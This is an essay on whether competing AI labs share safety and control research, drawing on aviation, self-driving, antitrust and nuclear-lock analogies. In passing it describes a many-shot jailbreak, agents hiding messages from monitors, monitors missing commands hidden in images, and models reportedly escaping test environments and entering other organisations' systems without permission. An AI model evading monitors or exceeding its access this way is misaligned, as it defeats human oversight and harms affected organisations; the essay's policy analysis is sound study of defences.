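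Amodei admits that while a leading company can do more to raise the others' standards, it also speeds up the whole field by staying ahead. Judging his own company, he thinks Anthropic has made many mistakes but that its record supports the strategy, and says it has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making the pledge depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. But pausing would set a company back far more than publishing a paper would, so labs could still be willing to publish even if competition weakens their pledges.

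### What each lab publishes

The Future of Life Institute also counts each company's published technical safety papers relevant to extreme risks. It leaves out model cards (the reports that accompany new models) and research focused on capabilities.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
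| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three companies wrote 90% of these papers. The count gives a minor paper the same weight as a major one, and outsiders don't know how much research each lab did without publishing it, so the table can't directly measure how much they withhold.

The evidence of deliberate withholding is clearest at Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that the company had made it harder to publish research in order to protect its competitive edge, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Generative AI papers it considered "strategic" had to wait six months, and ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that the company did not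 allow some papers out at all. The company also held back work showing Google's models performing worse or exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

The rules covered AI research in general, and nobody has said how many safety papers they affected. The company's count fell to nine in 2025 and then recovered to a rate of about 17 a year. A six-month embargo would produce a dip like that, but so could chance when the numbers are this small. Google was also slow to publish its safety reports in spring 2025. On 2 April a spokesperson said the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was "forthcoming", and a week later Fortune (2025) found it still hadn't appeared.

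**OpenAI.** Current and former staff give different accounts of how much safety research the company publishes. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of its safety work "isn't published". Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that OpenAI does publish most of its research on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Both could be right, because French-Owen was describing work that mostly dealt with practical problems such as hate speech and self-harm. But Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met resistance on several projects that drew attention to existential risk, and Gao acknowledged that his own experience might be unusual.

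A former policy researcher at OpenAI said it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. The company's disclosures in 2026 partly fit that description. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained to work for long periods had failed in ways that the company's tests had missed. Before publishing this, OpenAI had paused access to the model, built new tests and added monitoring. Still, the post was fairly candid. OpenAI has also described how it monitors its internal coding agents, operational detail that a rival could use.

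A senior Anthropic employee said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when doing so hurt it commercially, though not everything was published. A lead researcher there said more recently that staff were "generally very free to publish" but weighed how useful a paper would be against the effort of writing it. Both comments are anonymous and come from people describing their own employer, but the rise from seven papers in 2023 to 20 in 2025 gives them some support.

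**Meta, xAI and the Chinese labs.** Almost nothing is public about these companies' publication rules. The institute's reviewers criticized Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which may discourage former staff from discussing what the company withholds. They found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, so it may have little safety research to withhold. DeepSeek gives away its models' parameters and has even released checkpoints from partway through training, so secrecy is unlikely to explain its lack of safety papers. Z.ai has no safety papers either, but it told the institute that it logs all internal use of its models and checks the logs for unexpected actions by the AI, which is a form of control work.

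### Hoarding or lack of time

If labs leave research unpublished because they lack time, the unpublished work should cover all subjects more or less equally. If they deliberately withhold it, the unpublished work should mostly be research that helps competitors or embarrasses the company. The accounts from Google DeepMind fit deliberate withholding, those from Anthropic fit lack of time, and OpenAI seems to have some of both. Engineers also make many small improvements to safeguards that none of them would think worth a paper, although a rival might learn a lot from seeing them all together.

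Lack of time isn't always distinct from a decision to withhold, since a company that never has time to write up its safety work has decided that other things matter more. But the two problems need different remedies. If the obstacle is time, informal notes can help, and OpenAI now has a research blog for "informal updates", as does Anthropic's alignment team. A blog doesn't help if a manager thinks the result is too valuable to give away. Managers are most likely to think this about scalable oversight, because it does the most to improve a lab's models.

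### Crash data from self-driving cars

Makers of self-driving cars have faced a similar choice for longer. Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed twelve people from twelve organisations in 2023 to find out why these companies rarely share records of crashes and near-crashes (*My Precious Crash Data*, 2025). Most were engineers and researchers who handled the data. Half of the twelve worked for traditional carmakers and suppliers, and most of the rest for specialist driving-technology companies.

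All the interviewees saw benefits in sharing data. One complained about the number of companies driving round the San Francisco Bay Area to record the same streets. They worried more about what the data would reveal about their company than about privacy, since most already blurred people's faces. The data could show how a company defines a dangerous event, how its software and sensors work, where its cars still fail, and who might be liable. One company had worked out that it could find serious collisions with cyclists by searching its recordings for a person lying on the ground, and anyone who received its labelled data could learn this method. Labelling is also expensive, and another company had an in-house team of 600 to 700 people for it.

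Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that companies share safety lessons while keeping their designs private. Companies could put dangerous road situations into a shared simulator without revealing how their own cars handle them. University researchers could act as intermediaries, and governments could help pay for preparing the data and require companies to share only the part that others need for safety. Some interviewees preferred to exchange a model that each company trains on its own data, so that the data stays within the company. For AI labs, the nearest equivalent to the shared simulator is a common set of tests for failures.

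The study has limits. The researchers found their interviewees through personal contacts, all of the views are Western, and the people who handle data are often not the ones who decide whether to share it. The comparison with AI also breaks down in several places:

- A company can't remove the human driver until its car is safe enough, so safety data is close to the core of the product. An AI lab can sell a very useful model without knowing how to prevent a catastrophe.
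- Somebody has to drive a great many miles to record rare crashes. An AI lab can often reproduce a failure from a short description, so it needs less of the original data.
- A car crash kills people near the car, and a competitor may even gain customers from it. An AI catastrophe could also kill the people who withheld the method that would have prevented it.

The first difference suggests that AI labs would lose less by sharing most of their control research than carmakers do by sharing crash data, and the third suggests that they would gain more. The comparison is closer for graders, because a grader is expensive to build and directly improves the product.

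### What airlines do instead

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but had no system for warning other airlines.

In 1976 the American government set up a confidential system for reporting aviation near misses. NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to confess to the regulator that could suspend their licences. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. A pilot who unintentionally broke a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Airlines also now check data from routine flights, as well as reading a plane's "black box" after a crash, so they can find problems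 before anyone gets hurt.

Airlines compete on fares and routes, and a report about confusing instructions reveals nothing about either. They also fly similar aircraft into the same airports, so one crew's mistake is likely to recur at another airline. AI labs are in a similar position with many failures, as the blackmail tests suggested, but they lack the protection that aviation gives people who report mistakes. A lab that reports a near miss today can expect headlines and perhaps a lawsuit. A confidential reporting system with limited immunity would remove much of that risk. It wouldn't persuade a lab to share its graders, just as Boeing doesn't give Airbus its designs because pilots file safety reports.

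## How competing companies share safety work now

In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement that is the closest thing AI companies have to the airlines' reporting system, though it is private, voluntary and much narrower. As with most channels between competing labs, companies can share news of problems through it more easily than methods for solving them.

### The Frontier Model Forum

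Six companies take part: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), whatever they share must fall into one of three categories:

- Weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks or ways of corrupting the data a model learns from.
- Threats, meaning people who try to break into models or manipulate them, and how they go about it.
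- Capabilities that could do harm on a large scale, such as hacking, helping to make biological weapons, or acting autonomously.

A recipient may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, including safety research, testing, monitoring systems, and generating training data to close a known safety gap. The rule is sensible but hard to enforce. If OpenAI told Google that an unreleased model could work alone for a week, Google's managers would find it hard to ignore that when planning next year's products.

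Some control research fits these categories. If Google's agents found a way to pass messages that a monitor couldn't read, Google could report that as a weakness. A method for training a better monitor fits less well, and a grader for work that people can't judge doesn't seem to fit at all. The Forum kept the scope narrow so that teams would hear about the problems they work on without being overwhelmed by unrelated information.

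Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, improved safety protocols and information about security flaws, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum has also used this material to write guidance and build test datasets for requests that could be innocent or dangerous, such as some questions about biology. It credits the first year of sharing with "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but gives no examples of what changed or how much. Because the companies support the Forum, its claim is rather weak evidence that sharing helped.

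In the clearest example of how such sharing can work, which predates the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement, Anthropic told researchers at competing companies about a jailbreak before publishing it in April 2024, so they had time to prepare. The jailbreak filled a prompt with dozens or hundreds of invented conversations in which an assistant answered dangerous questions. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the Forum arranging similar notices about jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing.

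Companies outside the agreement, including xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, receive no information through it. Hugging Face is also outside it, so a warning sent through the Forum in July 2026 would not have reached Hugging Face while OpenAI's agents were attacking it. In February 2026 the Forum said it intended to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier companies. This could matter more than getting the six companies in the agreement to share more with each other, if the most dangerous lab is not one of them.

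Legal uncertainty also limits what members are willing to say. The Forum warns that companies will hold back if telling a competitor about a problem also triggers a duty to report it to a regulator. Its director told a congressional subcommittee in June that companies needed clear guidance on what antitrust and export control law allowed them to share, and on when information they gave the government voluntarily might become public (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). He thought guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. But three of the members were already exchanging information about Chinese distillation attempts by then, so companies seem willing to tolerate some legal doubt when they have a common grievance.

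### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, and in August they published the results together. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company temporarily relaxed some safeguards for the other's testers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*. Ordinary customers don't get this access, which let the testers see more of how the models themselves behaved, with less interference from filters.

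Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for sycophancy, sabotage, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that no model seemed seriously misaligned and that o3 behaved most robustly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped with misuse more readily, for instance by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. The praise for o3 is more believable because Anthropic had no commercial reason to praise a competitor's model.

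OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at deciding which instructions take priority when a developer and a user want different things. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. In a test of how often models invent facts, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered more often and got more wrong. The better behavior depends on what the user wants, so two labs can run the same test and still disagree about what counts as safe.

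The labs probably learned as much from the exchange about their tests as about their models. A test that a company has developed on its own models may reflect quirks of those models, and the company can check for this by running the test on another company's models. Anthropic's researchers said at the time that much of the work on alignment tests happens inside companies, which publish it late or not at all. Publishing the results together made some of that work public.

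The joint testing revealed little about scalable oversight or control. Each lab tested finished products in artificial situations and did not see how the other monitored its internal agents or graded its training runs. The results also dated quickly, since OpenAI had already released GPT-5 by the time they came out.

Competition also made sharing harder. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had broken its terms of service by using Claude for competitive purposes. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for safety tests. But a lab can use the same access to look for a competitor's weaknesses or learn about its strengths, and the competitor can't easily tell which the lab is doing.

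Both companies said they wanted more joint testing. They planned to stress-test each other's public models again in 2026, but they did not finalize the arrangement and were not obliged to. Each test between two companies needs a new agreement, so it may not happen if either company is too busy.

### Open tools

A lab can release its tests openly without negotiating with anyone. Besides Anthropic's Petri, the main examples include Inspect, a framework for running evaluations that the British government's institute released in 2024, and ControlArena, a software library for AI control experiments that the institute built with Redwood Research. In these experiments, a researcher can test a monitor against a model that attempts something forbidden. Any lab, including a Chinese one, can download these tools.

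Researchers can also use open tests to compare companies' models without the companies' cooperation. Anthropic describes a study in which members of its fellowship programme worked with researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company. They generated more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model has to choose between conflicting principles, then ran them on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The models often responded very differently, even those from the same company. The researchers used these disagreements to find contradictions in a model specification, the document in which a company describes how its models should behave. A company can fix such a contradiction without learning anything about how a rival trains its models.

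Open release works worst for tests that a model must not have seen before. Once a scenario is on the internet, it can end up in the next model's training data, and that model may then recognise it. A lab can therefore keep a set of scenarios private and release only the program that runs them. The recipient then has to write its own scenarios, which takes more effort but gives a better test.

A lab that runs Petri also doesn't have to report a bad result. Other labs can run the same tool on its public models, but not on the more capable ones it uses internally.

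### Talks between the three leading labs

On 15 September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, disclosed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. He compared this to cooperation between airlines, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The talks began before Amodei published his proposal to pace the frontier, which came out three days before Lehane's disclosure. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies had already discussed creating a standards body by then.

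Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are going ahead with an AI safety group without government oversight and hope to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It will apparently be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

Companies usually share a fair amount of research when they write a standard together. Suppose the three labs want a rule that a monitor must catch a certain proportion of an agent's attempts to copy itself to another computer. To choose the proportion, they have to agree on a test, run it, and compare the results. If Google's monitor catches twice as many attempts as OpenAI's, OpenAI's engineers will want to know why. Even if Google declines to explain, they will know that a better monitor is possible.

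The labs might set the standard at a level all three can already meet, which would give the lab with the best monitor no reason to describe it. Government oversight would not necessarily prevent this, since regulators also rely on companies to tell them what is feasible. But an outsider would have less interest in making the test easy.

### Embedded evaluators

Amodei's plan would put outsiders inside each lab, with offices, access badges and company laptops. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow Anthropic, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Embedded evaluators would see what the other channels miss, such as how a lab grades its training runs and what its staff do when an alarm goes off.

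How much of this reaches another lab depends on the evaluator's contract. Suppose an evaluator works at both Anthropic and OpenAI and discovers that Anthropic's monitor misses commands hidden in image files. It could advise OpenAI to test for hidden commands without mentioning Anthropic, and that would do Anthropic almost no harm. But if Anthropic has also found a clever fix, the evaluator can't pass it on without giving away Anthropic's work, and can't easily forget it when OpenAI asks for suggestions.

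Other professions usually keep the teams serving competing clients apart. An accounting firm may audit two rival banks with different staff who don't discuss their clients. Separating evaluators' teams this way would protect the labs' secrets but remove most of the benefit of having the same evaluator at both. A better compromise would let evaluators pass on failures and tests for them, but require the lab's permission to share anything else. The labs would have to agree to this before anyone found something embarrassing.

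### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). The Accord followed a run of similar failures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed models reaching beyond their test environments, and that Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without permission. Perhaps all three companies ran into the problem separately, in which case sharing would have been useful, or perhaps the first disclosure prompted the others to check, in which case sharing did some good.

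The text calls for four layers of protection, according to the long excerpts in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Each company sets up internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an "independent external auditor or evaluator" checks them again. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

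None of this requires a lab to share research with another lab. All four layers concern a company's own controls, and the reports go to that company's board. The text starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that the companies also agree to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. These meetings could become a way to share methods, but a company could keep its promise by attending them and saying very little.

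On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on target dates, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026 each company should have formed its internal team, hired an external auditor, and announced a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have held a board committee meeting. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

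These controls are close to what researchers mean by AI control. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, describes monitoring that ensures models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Six companies will therefore be writing standards for much the same safeguards at the same time. Unless they compare drafts, they may well produce six different standards, and auditors will have no common measure for comparing the companies' controls.

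If the roadmaps are detailed, competitors could learn from them. An auditor who works for several of the companies could also spread good practice, within the same limits as an embedded evaluator. But the Accord doesn't provide for either kind of sharing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

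The arrangements don't cover the same companies either. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Forum but did not sign the Accord, while Nvidia and SpaceX signed the Accord but don't belong to the Forum. Meta is in both but does not appear to be one of the three labs behind the standards body. A finding that Google shares through one channel may therefore not reach a company that another channel would have reached.

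### What antitrust law allows

Antitrust law is meant to stop competitors from making deals at their customers' expense. Lehane said that OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver to coordinate with Anthropic and Google on safety, and Altman said much the same. Amodei thinks some coordination needs government help. Both views are probably right, because they concern different kinds of agreement.

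In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds as illegal regardless of their justification, mainly agreements to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers. They judge most other agreements, including most exchanges of information, by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A lab that shares a test for deception improves a competitor's product without raising prices, so it should face little legal risk. Sharing release dates, prices or plans for new data centres would be much riskier, because competitors could use them to avoid competing.

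There are precedents for technical sharing. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce US antitrust law, said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A 1984 law also requires courts to weigh the benefits of joint research projects. If the partners notify the government of a project, anyone who wins an antitrust suit against them over it can recover only their actual losses, instead of the usual three times as much. Congress extended this protection to standards bodies in 2004, but not to the companies that take part in them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could therefore still face triple damages for what they did inside their new organisation.

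European Union law is broadly similar. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, except those that promote technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary and don't eliminate it. Competitors who do research together are automatically exempt if their combined market share is no more than 25%. The three leading labs could easily exceed that in some markets. They would then have to judge for themselves whether they met the four conditions above.

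A European case about diesel cars shows which kinds of technical cooperation between competitors are allowed. Engineers from Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen met regularly to discuss a system that cleans exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. In 2021 the European Commission found that for more than five years the companies had avoided competing to clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. It fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million, and Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. But the Commission did not object to the companies agreeing on a common shape for the filler neck, discussing quality standards for the fluid or jointly developing software to control the dose.

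By analogy, AI labs could develop a monitor together and agree on a minimum standard for it, but they could not agree that none of them would exceed that minimum. Such an agreement would be illegal and bad for safety, so the law does not conflict with the case for sharing here.

An older case is less favorable to sharing. In the 1950s the big American carmakers agreed to share their patents on pollution controls without charging each other. In 1969 the Justice Department sued, alleging that they had used the arrangement to delay fitting the devices. If every company gets an invention at the same time, none gains an advantage by being first, so none has much reason to hurry. The companies settled without admitting guilt and had to stop exchanging confidential information about developing such devices. AI labs that promise to share every safety method could likewise invent fewer. Sharing particular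 findings after making them carries less of this risk than promising in advance to share everything.

Agreements to slow down are harder to defend under antitrust law. In the 1970s an American engineers' society forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978. It said that Congress had decided in favour of competition, and that an industry could not defend a restriction by claiming that competition itself was harmful. Labs that agreed among themselves to delay their next models would have to make a similar claim. Common limits on the rate of progress are therefore the part of Amodei's plan that most clearly needs the government.

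The government could impose the same limit on every lab, so that they would not need an agreement. It could also use the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they follow a government-approved voluntary agreement. The Federal Emergency Management Agency set up such an agreement in 2020 so that medical suppliers could coordinate during the pandemic. Congress could also pass a new antitrust exemption. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrow one that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract their data. In September, Claims Journal reported that their bill had become part of an annual defence bill, but that any AI proposal had a slim chance of passing before the end of the year.

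If most safety sharing is already legal, the bill's main benefit would be certainty. A company's lawyers may advise against a harmless exchange because even a failed lawsuit costs millions of dollars and gives the other side a chance to search the company's emails. According to a photo caption in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), American antitrust regulators are already signalling scepticism about an exemption. They have some reason to be sceptical, since companies could use a loosely written "safety" exemption to discuss almost anything. Written guidance with examples, which Meserole asked for, would remove much of the doubt without giving the companies immunity.

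### Whether standards would shut competitors out

The other worry is that leading labs will use cooperation to get rid of smaller competitors. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis of trying to capture AI regulation for their own benefit. He worried that fear of catastrophe would lead to rules against open-weight models. Meta was giving its own models away at the time, so LeCun had an interest in the argument too.

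Companies have misused standards bodies in this way before. In 1980 American makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring in buildings, learned that a fire safety association might approve plastic conduit in its model code. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost 394 to 390. The steel makers argued that plastic pipes would give off toxic fumes in a fire, which was a real safety question. But the Supreme Court decided in 1988 that this kind of vote-packing could be challenged under antitrust law, even though the steel makers had followed the association's rules.

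An AI standard might require a developer to be able to shut down every copy of its model. OpenAI can do this with a model that runs only on computers it controls, but no developer can do it with a model that people have downloaded. The rule might be justified for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but if it applied to all models, it would also remove the cheapest competition to the companies that wrote it.

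Cost can have the same effect. Suppose meeting a standard costs $5 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a lab that takes in $10 billion, but a quarter of the budget for a start-up with $20 million to spend. The standards body could reduce the problem by applying its strictest rules only to the most capable models and giving small and open-weight developers a vote.

This worry supports wider sharing as much as it counts against cooperation. A standard becomes a barrier to start-ups if the large labs keep the tests and monitors it requires within a closed group, and releasing these tools would make it cheaper for start-ups to comply. The Forum's plan to share with non-members would therefore help competition as well as safety, although the non-members would also have to protect what they received.

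### Findings too sensitive to publish

Publishing the details of a safeguard can weaken it, because anyone trying to get round it learns what to avoid. OpenAI and Anthropic recently faced an extreme version of this problem when their AI systems found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secure. The companies told the government. The National Security Agency then asked them to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026).

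The companies replied on 5 December in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. Two days earlier, the White House had been slightly more guarded, saying that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post.

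The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. Discoveries like these may not stay inside one country or a few labs, and if others are going to find the same weaknesses, a pause mainly delays the people who would repair them.

Her argument also applies to AI control. If OpenAI's agents find a way past a common kind of monitor, Anthropic's agents may find it on their own soon afterwards, even if OpenAI publishes nothing. If OpenAI keeps the method secret, Anthropic won't be able to prepare for it.

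A flaw in a monitor is much easier to fix than a flaw in encryption, though. Replacing a widely used encryption method takes years, because it means updating banks, phones and government systems all over the world and telling the organisations responsible why. Only a few companies run frontier agents, and each could probably change its monitor within days or weeks. Private sharing therefore works better for flaws in AI control than for flaws in cryptography. Security researchers often tell the affected companies about a flaw privately, give them a fixed period to fix it, commonly 90 days, and then publish. Labs could do the same with most flaws in their monitors.

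Labs can share privately with each other or go through an intermediary. Direct contact is faster, and an engineer who built a monitor can answer questions about it. But it also shows a competitor where the lab's defences are weak, and it depends on the two companies being on good terms. Six companies would need 15 agreements if each signed one with every other, but only six if they used an intermediary.

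An intermediary can also conceal which lab a report came from and notice when several labs report what looks like the same failure. NASA does both with pilots' safety reports. But an intermediary that holds every lab's unfixed weaknesses is an attractive target for spies, and it needs staff who understand the reports well enough to tell which are urgent. The Forum already has the legal and technical arrangements for confidential exchange, but its members run frontier labs, so a company might prefer to report an embarrassing near miss to an independent body.

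For an urgent flaw that affects a known competitor, direct contact is probably best, followed by a notice through the Forum. An independent intermediary suits near misses and labs that don't trust each other.

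## What nuclear safety transfers show about helping an adversary

In the 1960s the United States explained to the Soviet Union how it was putting locks on its nuclear weapons, even though hostile states can't take a broken agreement to court as commercial rivals in one country can. Supporters of sharing AI safety research with China often cite this case. In the 1990s American officials refused to give China the same kind of help, and their reasons apply much better to some AI methods than to others.

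### A lock on the bomb

A permissive action link (PAL) stops anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon without the right code. The first ones were little more than combination locks. A later version had a five-number code that could be split between two people. Each would know three of the numbers, with only the middle one shared, so neither could open the lock alone.

By 1960 the United States had placed nuclear weapons with NATO forces in Europe, some partly in the hands of allies. American officials worried about "an ally seizing a weapon" or "a psychotic attempt to fire one", according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. President Kennedy's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) committed the government to buying permissive action links (PALs) for all the weapons in NATO commands, including those with American forces.

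Locks on American weapons could not stop a Soviet officer from firing without orders. An unauthorised Soviet missile could still destroy an American city and start a war, so the United States had a selfish reason to want Soviet weapons locked too. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the American locks at an arms control conference in Michigan, in a public speech that the administration meant partly for Soviet readers. Soviet scientists probably also learned of the idea in informal meetings with American scientists. Bucknall and colleagues note that early PALs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets. Soviet engineers could use the principle, a switch that blocks arming until someone enters a code, to design locks for their own warheads.

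The Soviet Union developed a similar system, but it is hard to say how much the American description helped. Soviet leaders had strong reasons to stop their own generals from acting alone, whatever they thought of American safety. AI control is similar in this respect, because a Chinese company doesn't want its agents to disobey it either.

Even the United States, which invented the locks, was slow to install them. Military commanders feared that a lock would fail, or that nobody would have the code, when they needed the weapon. In 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, found that some short-range weapons still had no PALs. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Air Force kept the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force replied that nobody had ever used eight zeros to enable a Minuteman, but this could be true even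 if Blair was right, because nobody had ever fired one in a war. An AI lab could similarly install a rival's monitor but set it so that it almost never raises an alarm.

### When a description is enough

In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding asks why some attempts to help a rival with nuclear safety succeed and others fail. He compares American dealings with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, China in the 1990s, Pakistan around 2000 and Russia after the Cold War. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, highlights two factors in Ding's explanation, the complexity of the technology and the trust between the two sides. A description is enough to share a simple device, but a complex one also requires know-how that the sender's engineers may never have written down and can pass on only by working with the recipient's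 engineers. Working together risks exposing each side's secrets, so neither will begin without a good deal of trust.

Early PALs were simple, but later designs placed parts of the lock deep inside the warhead. They allowed only a few wrong codes and could disable the weapon if someone kept guessing. One weapons designer said that bypassing the lock should be about as hard as taking out a patient's tonsils from the wrong end. Making the lock part of the bomb made it hard to remove, but it also meant that American engineers could no longer explain the lock fully without explaining a good deal about the bomb.

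When China asked for information about PALs in the early 1990s, the Clinton administration refused because it feared revealing too much about American weapons. The same fear came up over Pakistan. *No PALs For Paks* (Lewis, 2007) quotes a New York Times report that officials had debated helping Pakistan at least twice, after its nuclear tests in 1998 and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Many of the government's nuclear experts were in favour because they thought Pakistan's arsenal was among the most vulnerable to terrorists. Officials at the State Department and elsewhere ruled that the transfer would break the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and American law. The Pakistanis also worried that American PALs might contain a secret "kill switch" that would let Washington turn off their weapons.

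According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), American policymakers also worried that Pakistan would keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness if it had better control over them. Instead of the locks, the United States gave Pakistan helicopters, night-vision equipment and training for its guards. Pakistan is believed to have built its own version of the locks.

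The United States cooperated much more closely with Russia. From 1994, American and Russian weapons scientists worked together on storing and monitoring nuclear material. They agreed on security rules in advance and kept mostly to procedures and general techniques, so neither side had to show the other its designs. In Ding's account, trust between experts made this complex cooperation possible.

The explanation is plausible, but it is based on only four cases, and the same country offered the help in all of them. Russia was also short of money in the 1990s, and both governments feared that someone would steal Russian warheads. Their shared interest was so strong that they might have cooperated even if their scientists had trusted each other less.

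The Chinese case suggests that trust between scientists may not be enough either. Siegfried Hecker ran Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, from 1986 to 1997. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026), he recalls that after relations opened in the early 1970s, China was eager to learn about nuclear science and safety, and the Americans were eager to resume working together. American and Chinese weapons scientists held an exchange on arms control from 1994 until 1999, the year a congressional committee accused China of stealing American weapon designs. More recently, rivalry between the two countries has derailed official work on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear risks, though experts from both countries still met near Beijing in July 2026.

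### Measuring explosions together

The United States and the Soviet Union also developed a safety-related method together when neither had a finished one the other would accept. A 1974 treaty limited their underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they disagreed about how to measure an explosion's size, and for years neither country ratified the treaty. At a December 1987 summit, they agreed to compare their methods on real explosions, according to a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988). They called this the Joint Verification Experiment.

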